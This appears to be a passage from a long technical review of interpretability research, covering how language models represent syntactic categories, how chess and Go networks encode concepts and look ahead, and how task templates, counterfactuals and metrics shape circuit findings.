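Desai and Nair repeated part of the experiment on a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 12. The model may share a representation between questions and topicalization, but that representation varied with the words used and was much less general than the one linguists propose. The model also needed far more language than children, who show signs of understanding these dependencies at 18 months.

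### A category that split

Constructions can share a direction in the residual stream even if different components put the information there. Kumon and Yanaka therefore patched individual attention heads in Pythia 1B, a method that requires no training. The same few heads, especially 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, carried information to the final word in all seven filler-gap constructions.

They then multiplied these heads' outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. As the factor increased, accuracy mostly rose on filler-gap sentences, including types they hadn't used to find the heads. It also rose on subject-verb agreement across a distractor. These heads may therefore help process long-distance dependencies in general, not only filler-gap ones. This is compatible with the weak transfer to agreement in the previous experiment,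 because one head can carry different information along different directions.

Negative polarity items, such as "any", gave a different result. One traditional theory is that "any" is allowed in downward monotone positions, where replacing a word with a more specific one preserves truth. A network that followed this theory might have a single variable for all the contexts that permit "any", such as "no", "if" and "only". But Kumon and Yanaka found no common mechanism across eight such constructions. For instance, information from "no" reached the final word in earlier layers, and conditionals and superlatives relied on different components. Linguists had already found problems with the simple theory, since "any" also occurs in questions, which aren't downward monotone. The result therefore counts against downward monotonicity as the relevant category more than against using linguistics as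 a source of hypotheses.

Kumon and Yanaka also tested DAS on sentences with new vocabulary and new templates. Its scores fell sharply, while ordinary patching gave consistent results. Directions that seem to represent syntax may therefore depend partly on the words used to find them.

### When the particular words matter

An island is a construction that a phrase supposedly can't move out of, such as a pair of verb phrases joined by "and". This rule correctly excludes "I know what he hates art and loves", but people accept "I know what he looked down and saw", which has much the same structure.

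In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) tested 25 language models on 33 such verb phrases that human participants had rated. The more acceptable people found a sentence, the more strongly the models linked "what" to a gap, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. Boguraev and Mahowald then learned directions from ordinary embedded questions in three of the models. These directions had larger effects on the joined verb phrases when the model itself treated the gap as acceptable. They conclude that such sentences use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism, but that something blocks it more or less strongly depending on the words.

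Part of the second correlation is to be expected, because even a perfect swap can change little if a model makes nearly the same predictions after "what" as after "that". The swaps' success in the acceptable sentences is better evidence for a shared mechanism. A high-level model with a yes-or-no variable for "island" would miss the variation between verb phrases. It needs a graded variable, and linguists don't yet agree on what determines its value. Boguraev and Mahowald searched ordinary text for states similar to the ones that control the blocking, which led them to suggest that the models represent "and" differently in the two kinds of sentence.

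### Transfer between languages

Linguists also propose that different languages share syntactic structure. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models and 15 languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They learned a direction in one language and applied it in another, for subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender ("James lied because he") and filler-gap dependencies, though not every language has every construction.

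The directions transferred between languages much better than to unrelated constructions or arbitrary answers. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, but the languages didn't form clear family groups. In mGPT, the only model whose training data could be examined, languages that provided a lot of transfer also tended to receive a lot. These "hubs" were the languages most similar to all the others. The amount of training data predicted hub status less well than similarity did for all three phenomena, though for pronoun gender its correlation was still 0.72, compared with 0.85 for similarity. Each correlation is based on at most 13 languages.

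Since the sentences were close translations, a direction might encode the meanings of particular words instead of a grammatical feature. One argument Boguraev and colleagues give against this is that transfer depends on grammatical similarity. But in their data, languages with similar grammar also share more tokens and related words, so this argument is not decisive. Their stronger evidence is that directions for agreement and gaps still worked when the expected answers were new words, and that transfer occurred between languages with different scripts.

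### Do minimal pairs presuppose the category?

In their study of English, Boguraev and colleagues take transfer as strong evidence that networks learn abstract structure of the kind linguists describe, and argue that such experiments can help improve linguistic theory. One objection is that the researcher has already put the category into the data. If every pair differs only in whether it has a filler, a method that looks for the difference will find something that can be labelled FILLER_PRESENT, because any network that predicts the next word well has to react to that difference somehow.

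The objection is strong against experiments on a single construction, especially with a method that can also find directions for "dog" and "give". It is weaker against transfer between constructions, because the pairs don't guarantee that a direction found in questions will work on clefts. The negative polarity experiments also used pairs, and the expected unity didn't appear.

However, the pairs limit what researchers can discover. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual form for two things as well as a singular and a plural. A direction learned from English might transfer poorly to Arabic because of the dual, but the experiment couldn't identify the cause. Similarly, the researchers found the difference between "who" and "what" only because they had varied the word.

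Researchers also haven't agreed on how much transfer makes a category real. Partial transfer could mean that a network follows the linguists' rule imperfectly, or that the category is fuzzy, perhaps in people too. Comparing theories that group the same sentences differently would be more informative than testing whether one category shows enough transfer. For example, if "any" depends on downward monotonicity, a direction learned from "no" should transfer to "if" but not to questions.

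## Human chess and Go knowledge as a hypothesis about game-playing networks

Chess and Go experts have extensive and useful knowledge, but it is incomplete. Nobody can write down a short rule for finding the best move in a chess position, whereas linguists can say which noun a verb should agree with.

Much human knowledge of chess and Go consists of named concepts. Chess players talk about material (the pieces each side has, weighted by value), king safety, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. The empty points next to a group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes. A ladder is a chase across the board in which each of the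 attacker's moves threatens a capture and forces a reply.

Experts also have a procedure, which is to consider a move, the opponent's best reply and their own best next move, then judge the resulting position:

value(m1) = min over m2 of [ max over m3 of E(position after m1, m2, m3) ]

Here m1 is the move under consideration, m2 is the reply, m3 is the next move, and E is the player's judgement of a position, which draws on concepts like king safety.

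A network could represent all these concepts without following the procedure. It could instead evaluate the current position and choose a move that usually works in similar ones. A network could also look ahead using an E that matches no human concept. So evidence that a network represents the concepts is not evidence that it follows the procedure, or vice versa.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

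DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it can't have picked up human concepts from human games. It combines a network, which suggests moves and predicts the result, with a separate program that searches possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied the network alone.

They took most of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for things like king safety and threats. They added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. They then trained linear probes for each concept at every layer and at many points in the network's training, using positions from recorded human games.

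Many concepts started to be readable at around 32,000 of the million training steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth of 20 layers explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept improving through the layers, which suggests the network takes at least some of the opponent's possible moves into account. Threats and material imbalance were easiest to read in early layers and much harder later, perhaps because the network uses them in further calculations and then discards them. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read in any layer.

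McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's evaluation of a position from the concepts. Material became important first, at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and former world champion, had independently reached a similar view from games between versions of AlphaZero. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

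### From reading a concept to changing it

As with any probe, a high score may come from something that only correlates with the concept. Low scores are also ambiguous. McGrath and colleagues restricted their probes to a few neurons, so the probes could miss a concept spread across the board, and the network might judge threats differently from Stockfish.

Some of the probes' errors seem to reflect such differences. Among the positions with the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score, the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did in 12. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore unfinished exchanges because its search plays them out, but AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one, so its network has to take them into account.

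McGrath and colleagues explain that it's difficult to test one concept by changing the position, because the change can also affect other concepts. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Changing the network's internal state avoids this problem but may create states that never occur in normal play.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, made such changes in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They first broke the network's computations into features, which are directions that are active only on certain squares, and checked some of them against chess rules. One feature for an opposing knight matched its rule perfectly. Another seemed to mark squares where the opposing queen threatens mate, but only 67% of its activations fitted that description,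 and it was active on only 10% of all such squares.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Black's rook would defend the pawn, but a black knight on g7 is in the way. A feature for squares covered by the rook was active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activation to h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as expected if the network now treats the pawn as defended.

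The same position also shows a limit of human concepts. The network slightly preferred another move to the checkmate, but removing a feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. That pawn plays no part in the mate, so no human explanation of the position would give it such a role.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested the procedure in an earlier Leela network, without the program's external search. This network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It scores a move using only the final vectors at the move's starting and ending squares. The researchers guessed that the network would also store future moves on the squares involved.

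In their example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count these as the first, second and third moves. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

#### Choosing the positions

Most chess positions don't require much calculation, so Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles on the website Lichess and kept those that met three conditions:

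- A much smaller network gave each of the player's right moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of them at least 50%.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's expected reply at least 50%, so the line was fairly forced.

This left about 22,500 puzzles. The results therefore concern hard positions that Leela solves, not its play in general.

Activation patching also required a second position for each puzzle, which they made by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that made Leela rate the right move as bad but barely altered the smaller network's output. Such changes should affect calculation more than simple rules of thumb.

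#### Patching a future square

The researchers copied the state of one square at a time from the altered position into the original. The square they had altered mattered most in early layers, the square of the third move stood out in middle layers, and the square of the first move mattered most in late layers. Copying the third-move square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged 0.55.

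They then looked for attention heads that carry this information. The most important was L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), which often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Zeroing the single attention weight between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect, so the drop isn't just a result of zeroing part of the network.

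Other heads attend along the paths of particular pieces. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When a rook makes the third move, for example, the rook heads might compute what it would attack from its new square. In the heads matching the moved piece, the researchers blocked attention to its new square from every square except the one it came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles that continued beyond the third move. Blocking the same attention in heads for other pieces had little effect.

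A probe given the first move's square identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

Together these results are strong evidence that the network uses information about its own next move. But the patches only made the right move less likely. A fuller test would be to copy a different third move into the network and predict which first move it would then choose.

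### How closely this follows a player's calculation

The evidence is weakest for the opponent's reply, because Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect on the second move's square. They suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. The second explanation fits the formula above, because removing the best reply can only raise the value of a move. If that explanation is right, the test could not detect the reply even if the network calculated it.

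The evidence is also strongest for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the puzzles. In the other puzzles, the effects were much weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this dependence over longer lines of play. It labels each puzzle by the squares its moves land on, so in a 112 puzzle the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another. The fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles but barely any in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move captures the piece that has just moved. The formula does not predict this difference. Head L12H12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate,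 and head L12H17 in lines that don't.

Probes could still detect the seventh move (the player's fourth, counting the one about to be played), though with low accuracy. L12H12 appears to handle later moves much as it handles the third, which suggests a reusable mechanism that responds to certain patterns of squares.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was roughly undecided between two good lines. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. We'd expect this if the network compares continuations, and it is more specific evidence than a drop in the right move's score. Lin and colleagues found that the two leading moves in a position depend on largely separate sets of features. On average, 7% of the features among the 100 most important for either move were among the 100 most important for both. The network processes these moves in parallel,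 whereas a human player usually examines them one after another.

None of these experiments shows that the network constructs the position after each move. It might recognize a pattern in which a knight sacrifice on g6 goes with a rook check on h4, and link the two squares without working through the capture in between. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. "Look-ahead" is a fair name for using information about future moves, but the evidence that the network constructs each position in turn is much weaker.

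### Finding the right move without playing it

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network doesn't always play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, removed the contributions of Leela's later layers to see which move it would choose at each stage. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

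The same pattern could appear if one of the layers arrived at the correct move by chance, so the researchers repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The look-ahead mechanism seems to operate on both solved and forgotten puzzles.

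The network usually replaced a check or capture with a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safety, so they altered the internal state to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

This shows that a bias toward safe moves can keep the network from choosing the right one. But with the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so the change does more than recover answers that earlier layers had found. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, and a network that plays more aggressively will do better on them for that reason alone. The late layers help a lot in ordinary play, where the network's rating was about 1,670 without its last layer and 2,268 with it.

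When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so it was also right by the standard used in training. A high-level model of this network therefore needs another step after look-ahead, in which general preferences compete with the calculated result.

### Reading Go concepts from players' comments

Many Go concepts are hard to define as formulas, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used players' own words instead in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected about 9,500 full-size games with 458,000 comments from a teaching website, then trained probes to predict whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term.

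They tested one network trained to imitate human moves and another trained by self-play. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking:

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
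| Alive | safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Life | being safe from capture | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The low scores for "alive" and "life" may reflect how people comment on games rather than a missing concept in the networks. Commentators often leave out what both players already know, and they mention things that never happen on the board. When Tomlin and colleagues used simple rules to label walls, cuts, eyes and ladders, the average scores were 0.96 and 0.98, with ladders the lowest. The rule-based patterns were clearest in early layers and the players' terms in later ones. The researchers make no claim about whether the networks use any of this information.

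*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) provides causal evidence about ladders. It found that a small set of components in the Go program Leela Zero is responsible for judging whether a ladder will work, and that one channel very early in the network is overwhelmingly important. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a transformer whose attention maps resemble life-and-death and ladder patterns, but these maps come from two selected games and don't show what the attention does.

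### Groups that form a ring

Du avoided KataGo, a stronger Go program, because its programmers had already given it some of the concepts. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo's inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder can capture, and areas that stay safe even if their owner keeps passing. Finding these concepts inside KataGo would therefore be weak evidence that the network had learned them.

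Despite this help and its superhuman strength, KataGo has lost games because it misjudged the safety of large groups that form a ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a program trained to find KataGo's weaknesses discovered this one, and that a human expert learned to exploit it without a computer. More search didn't remove the problem. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that new versions of the attack still worked, in positions that people handle easily.

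The definition of a living group doesn't depend on the group's overall shape, so a network that applied it should judge a ring correctly even if it had rarely seen one. KataGo must have some way of judging life to play well, but it evidently uses an approximation that works for the groups that normally occur. Probes trained on ordinary games would probably score well on such an approximation.

We can't infer what the approximation is from the defeats alone. In a comment on Du's post, an expert Go player suggests that the network passes partial counts of eyes along a group and, when the group forms a ring, counts the same eyes more than once. The network would then rate the group as having two eyes and being permanently safe. Researchers could test this by changing the network's internal eye count for a ring and checking whether its evaluation of the group also changes.

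### Concepts that human theory lacked

These tests all begin with a concept people already have. *Chessformer* (2026) instead uses features learned without a list of concepts. Many of them correspond to forks, pins and other familiar tactics, and are most active on the squares involved. But people still have to recognize what a feature represents, and a strong network may use ideas that chess theory has never named.

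In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for chess concepts that were new to humans. They used versions from different stages of its training to select complex positions, then searched for directions in its internal state that represented concepts. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI system and a comparison with human games suggested that it was new.

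Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions with AlphaZero's moves, and got better at solving positions based on the same concepts. Four players are too few to show how widely people could learn these ideas, and their improvement doesn't prove that they formed the same concepts as the network. But it suggests that people can learn some variables missing from human theory, and that researchers can add them to later hypotheses.

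## What task templates take for granted

Jenner and colleagues selected their test positions from existing chess puzzles. In most of the other cases, researchers wrote the inputs themselves by filling in a template, such as "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [name] gave a [object] to".

To use interchange interventions, a researcher has to know where in the input each variable gets its value. There also has to be one right answer, and the high-level model has to predict the answer after any swap. Ordinary text rarely meets these conditions. In a novel, for example, "John gave a drink to" might continue with "Mary", "the dog" or "everyone", and no short algorithm predicts which.

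### Three designs

Every sentence in MQNLI, the dataset of sentences with several quantifiers, has the same slots in the same order, and a padding symbol fills the slot of any missing adjective or adverb. The object's adjective is therefore always in the same position, so Geiger and colleagues could search for each variable at a handful of positions and swap vectors between any two examples.

The algorithm being tested is also the program that labels the examples, so it is right on every example and gives a prediction for every swap. It also made it possible to train on the smallest set of examples from which a simple symbolic program could solve the whole test set. But such a dataset can't reveal where the algorithm is wrong about English, because all the labels come from the algorithm.

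For indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues filled the slots of their 15 templates with single-token words, so that words in the same slot line up. When they removed an attention head, they replaced its output with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over IOI sentences would have removed too little, because every IOI sentence repeats a name and the average would still carry that information. They also averaged within each template, since the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

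Because these averages preserve the grammar of the original sentences, the circuit describes how GPT-2 small chooses between the names, but explains little of how it predicts that a name should come next.

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues fixes the counterfactual inputs for each example in advance, so every submitted method has to pass the same test.

### Making rival variables disagree

One of the benchmark's tasks shows why researchers need to choose counterfactuals carefully. The prompt contains a statement that a box is brown, a question about its colour and four choices: A for gray, B for black, C for white and D for brown. The hypothesis is that the network first computes the position of the right choice (fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position (D).

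Suppose we swap part of the network's state and want to know whether it carried the position, the letter or nothing relevant. The table shows the expected answer in each case, for three possible counterfactual inputs:

| Counterfactual input | Nothing relevant | Position | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice second, letters A to D | D | B | B |
| Right choice fourth, letters Q to T | D | D | T |
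| Right choice second, letters Q to T | D | B | R |

With the first counterfactual, we can't distinguish the position from the letter, and with the second, we can't distinguish the position from a part of the state that does nothing. Only the third lets us distinguish all three.

Mueller and colleagues used all three kinds. In the best layer of each of three language models, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 91% to 100% for the position. Its average over layers was 77% to 78%. Swapping the whole state, which can't transfer one variable without the other, averaged 44% to 49%.

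They conclude that the counterfactual largely defines the task. Suppose the IOI counterfactual replaces a name with a random one. The network then has to prefer the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name or choosing between "Mary" and "John". It could succeed just by favouring names already in the sentence, so a circuit for this task might not need the heads that steer attention away from "John".

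### What one template can't distinguish

The narrower the data, the more algorithms produce the same outputs on it. On the IOI templates, for example, removing repeated names and avoiding the subject give the same answer, so researchers needed sentences from outside the templates, such as those in DoubleIO, to distinguish the two. When researchers also generate the training data, as Quirke and colleagues did when they added long carry cascades, their choices influence which algorithm the network learns.

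Words that fill the same slot aren't always interchangeable either. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts, each with one of eight objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The effect persisted when they generated the prompts with other random seeds.

They first suspected a direction in the network's internal state that responds to cryptographic keys, because it was active on almost exactly these prompts. But removing it lowered accuracy on them from 6.7% to 4.4%. The low accuracy may instead come from the scoring, which counts any word except the right name as a failure. "The keys to the" is a common phrase in English, so the network may have predicted "the", as in "the keys to the car", while still scoring "Mary" above "John". Comparing the scores of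 the two names on these prompts would show whether it did.

### The choice of metric

GPT-2 small's success on IOI depends heavily on how we measure it. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but the right name's average probability is only 49%. The wrong name usually gets little of the remaining probability, so most of it must go to other words.

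The network does worse when its top answer has to be the right name. Mueller and colleagues report an accuracy of 92%, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 79.7%, though part of this gap may come from their different prompts. On the same measure, Mueller and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B, which is about 65 times larger, got only 71%. Llama probably scores lower because it often ranks another sensible continuation first, not because it is worse at working out who receives the drink.

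The metric also determines which components belong in a circuit. Mueller and colleagues define a circuit's faithfulness as:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced by its counterfactual value. A circuit that matches the network has f = 1, and one that does the task better has f above 1. Researchers had used such measures for two different purposes, so Mueller and colleagues split this one into two scores, each calculated over circuits of many sizes. One rewards a high f, and the other penalizes any distance from 1. Including the negative name mover heads in IOI, which lower the correct name's logit, worsens a circuit's first score but can improve its second.

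### Pooling over templates

Most studies report one combined result for all their templates, which can hide differences between them. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied the two name orders in IOI separately, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The same attention heads were important for both orders, but the features were completely different.

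In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the correct next word is "Mary", the name that follows "and". According to Ge and colleagues, the network marks "Mary" as a name that comes after "and". The second "John" activates a feature that predicts "and", because "and" followed "John" the first time. At the final word, the network uses this information to find and copy the name after "and".

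Searching for the name after "and" can't work when the sentence starts with "When Mary and John", because that name is the wrong one. A different feature marks "Mary" as the likely main topic. The repetition of "John" suppresses that search, and the network retrieves the main topic instead.

Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous. It rests on one example of each order, and they traced the features' contributions without testing them by swaps. But Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with another method, which traces a separate circuit for each prompt. The circuits clustered by the order of the names in GPT-2 and by smaller changes in wording in Pythia 160M. The heads in different clusters received different signals for finding the right name.

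If this is right, the position variable in the revised model of IOI may combine two mechanisms, one for each of its values. An experiment that pools the two orders would still show that position matters.

A circuit can score well on pooled data even if it combines separate circuits for different tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* deliberately mixes two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the network reads a list of which object is in which box, then names the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit found on the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as circuits found on each task alone. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination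 of these two, which could not be seen from its scores.

The same study compared variants of single tasks, such as IOI with two or three people. Across three models, it tested 136 pairs of variants to see whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one failure, a circuit that Qwen2.5 used to find the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

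#### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits that look different can work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on continuing a repeated sequence, so that A B C D … A B C is followed by D, and changed only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits, and those for common words contained different connections from those for rare words.

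But these circuits worked about equally well on words of any frequency. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between groups also worked. Even repeated searches on the same group of words gave different circuits, probably because a network has several routes that can each perform the task and the search keeps only some of them. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

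Low overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement have little in common across templates, and concludes that the network processes the templates differently. That may be true, but showing it requires testing each circuit on the other templates. In the comparison of 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did, so overlap was almost no help in telling the first two cases apart.

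Makou and colleagues varied the words and not the sentence frames, so their result doesn't show that different templates share a mechanism either.

### Testing outside the template

Wang and colleagues defend narrow tasks by comparing them to model organisms in biology, where detailed work on one species leads to discoveries that apply to others. The defense is reasonable because experimenters in any field isolate a mechanism by changing one factor at a time, and a swap between two unrelated sentences would change many. The approach worked for copy suppression, where researchers first noticed the heads responsible in IOI sentences and later explained them by studying web text.

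The remedy for a template's narrowness is to test the mechanism found with it on other inputs. The mildest test uses new words. Mueller and colleagues keep a private set of IOI sentences with names and objects that don't occur in the public data. A harder test changes the content. They looked for the position variable again in multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, and DAS reached 88% in Gemma-2 and 84% in Llama-3.1 at the best layer. Because they learned new directions for these questions, the result shows that the high-level model carries over, but not that a particular alignment does.

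They also used natural text as a source of replacement states. In one task, the network completes a prompt such as "Paris is on the continent of", and half the counterfactual inputs are random Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. The prompt still has one right answer, and the expected result of a swap depends only on facts about the city, so the rest of the Wikipedia sentence can vary. DAS reached 83% to 85% for the continent at the best layer, but only 64% to 67% for the country. These scores combine both kinds of counterfactual, so they don't show how much harder the natural sentences were.

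The most direct test is by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They used sentences like "The key to the cabinet" to find a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B. They then tested it on other sentence structures and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia.

They measured necessity as the share of the network's preference for the right verb form that disappears when averages replace the circuit's values. To measure sufficiency, they swapped in the circuit's values from the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural, and measured how far the preference moved towards the one the network has on that other sentence.

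| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit did nearly as well on the Wikipedia sentences as on its own template, which is good evidence that the template hadn't created the mechanism. But it failed when the researchers added an adverb to the templates, and an average over 80 varied sentences could hide similar failures. The Wikipedia test also kept some of a template's controls, since the researchers had to know which noun was the subject in each sentence and wrote every counterfactual by hand.

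## Which variables to posit, and how fine-grained

After choosing a task's inputs, researchers choose the high-level model's variables by hypothesizing which quantities the network computes separately, which values each can take, and how the network encodes them. Any one of these choices can be wrong even if the others are right. In indirect object identification, the three-step algorithm used the wrong quantity, because the network relies more on the repeated name's position than on the name itself. In small addition networks, the written algorithm gave the carry three values, but the networks used two.

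### More variables, more ways to fail

A high-level model that goes straight from input to output fits any network that gives the right answers, but it doesn't explain how the network computes them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, place this model at one end of a scale, where a single variable holds the result of the whole computation and its rule is as complicated as the network. At the other end, each of perhaps a billion neurons is a variable with a simple rule, such as a dot product. A useful explanation lies in between, with few enough variables to keep track of and rules short enough to read.

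Each variable a researcher adds makes the model more informative, because the model then predicts the results of another set of swaps. Any of those predictions can fail, so a more detailed model tends to score lower than a vaguer one, even when both are broadly right.

### Four ways to check a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) compared hand-written algorithms with different variables as hypotheses about Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They gave Alpaca an item's price and asked it to say yes only if the price was between two amounts, such as $4.00 and $7.00. All the amounts were below $10. The gap between the two bounds was always between $2.50 and $7.50, because Alpaca made too many mistakes with smaller or larger gaps. Within that range, it got 85% of the answers right.

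They wrote four high-level models, each of which gives the right answer for every price:

- **Lower bound.** One yes-or-no variable records whether the price is above the lower bound. The final step checks the upper bound and combines the two results.
- **Both bounds.** Two yes-or-no variables record the two checks, and the output is yes if both are yes.
- **Midpoint.** The variable is the amount halfway between the bounds. The output is yes if the price is no further from it than half the width of the interval.
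- **Interval.** One variable holds both bounds, and the final step checks whether the price lies between them.

To see how their predictions differ, take a base input with bounds of $4.00 and $7.00 and a price of $5.00, for which the answer is yes. The table shows the expected answer after we copy one variable from each of four counterfactual inputs:

| Counterfactual input | Lower-bound check | Upper-bound check | Midpoint | Interval |
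|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 to $7.00, price $3.00 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $4.00 to $7.00, price $8.00 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| $4.50 to $9.50, price $6.00 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| $6.00 to $9.00, price $8.00 | yes | yes | no | no |

In the third row, the copied midpoint is $7.00. The base price of $5.00 is $2.00 away from it, which is more than $1.50, half the width of the base interval, so the answer should change to no. Copying the whole interval should leave the answer at yes, because $5.00 lies between $4.50 and $9.50.

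Wu and colleagues searched for the variables with a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each one takes up. They searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. These were the best interchange intervention accuracies, with the approximate scores for random rotations as a baseline:

| High-level model | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
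| Lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Both bounds | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | 60% |
| Interval | 72% | 60% |

The baselines differ because the swaps change the expected answer more often in some of the four models than in others. The two boundary checks score 36 to 40 points above their baselines and the other two models only 10 to 12, so the gap is wider than it is in the raw scores.

The model with only the lower-bound check scored slightly higher than the model with both checks, but both models can be correct, because if Alpaca computes both checks, it also computes the lower-bound one. Wu and colleagues think the model with both checks scored lower because two variables are harder to align at once than one.

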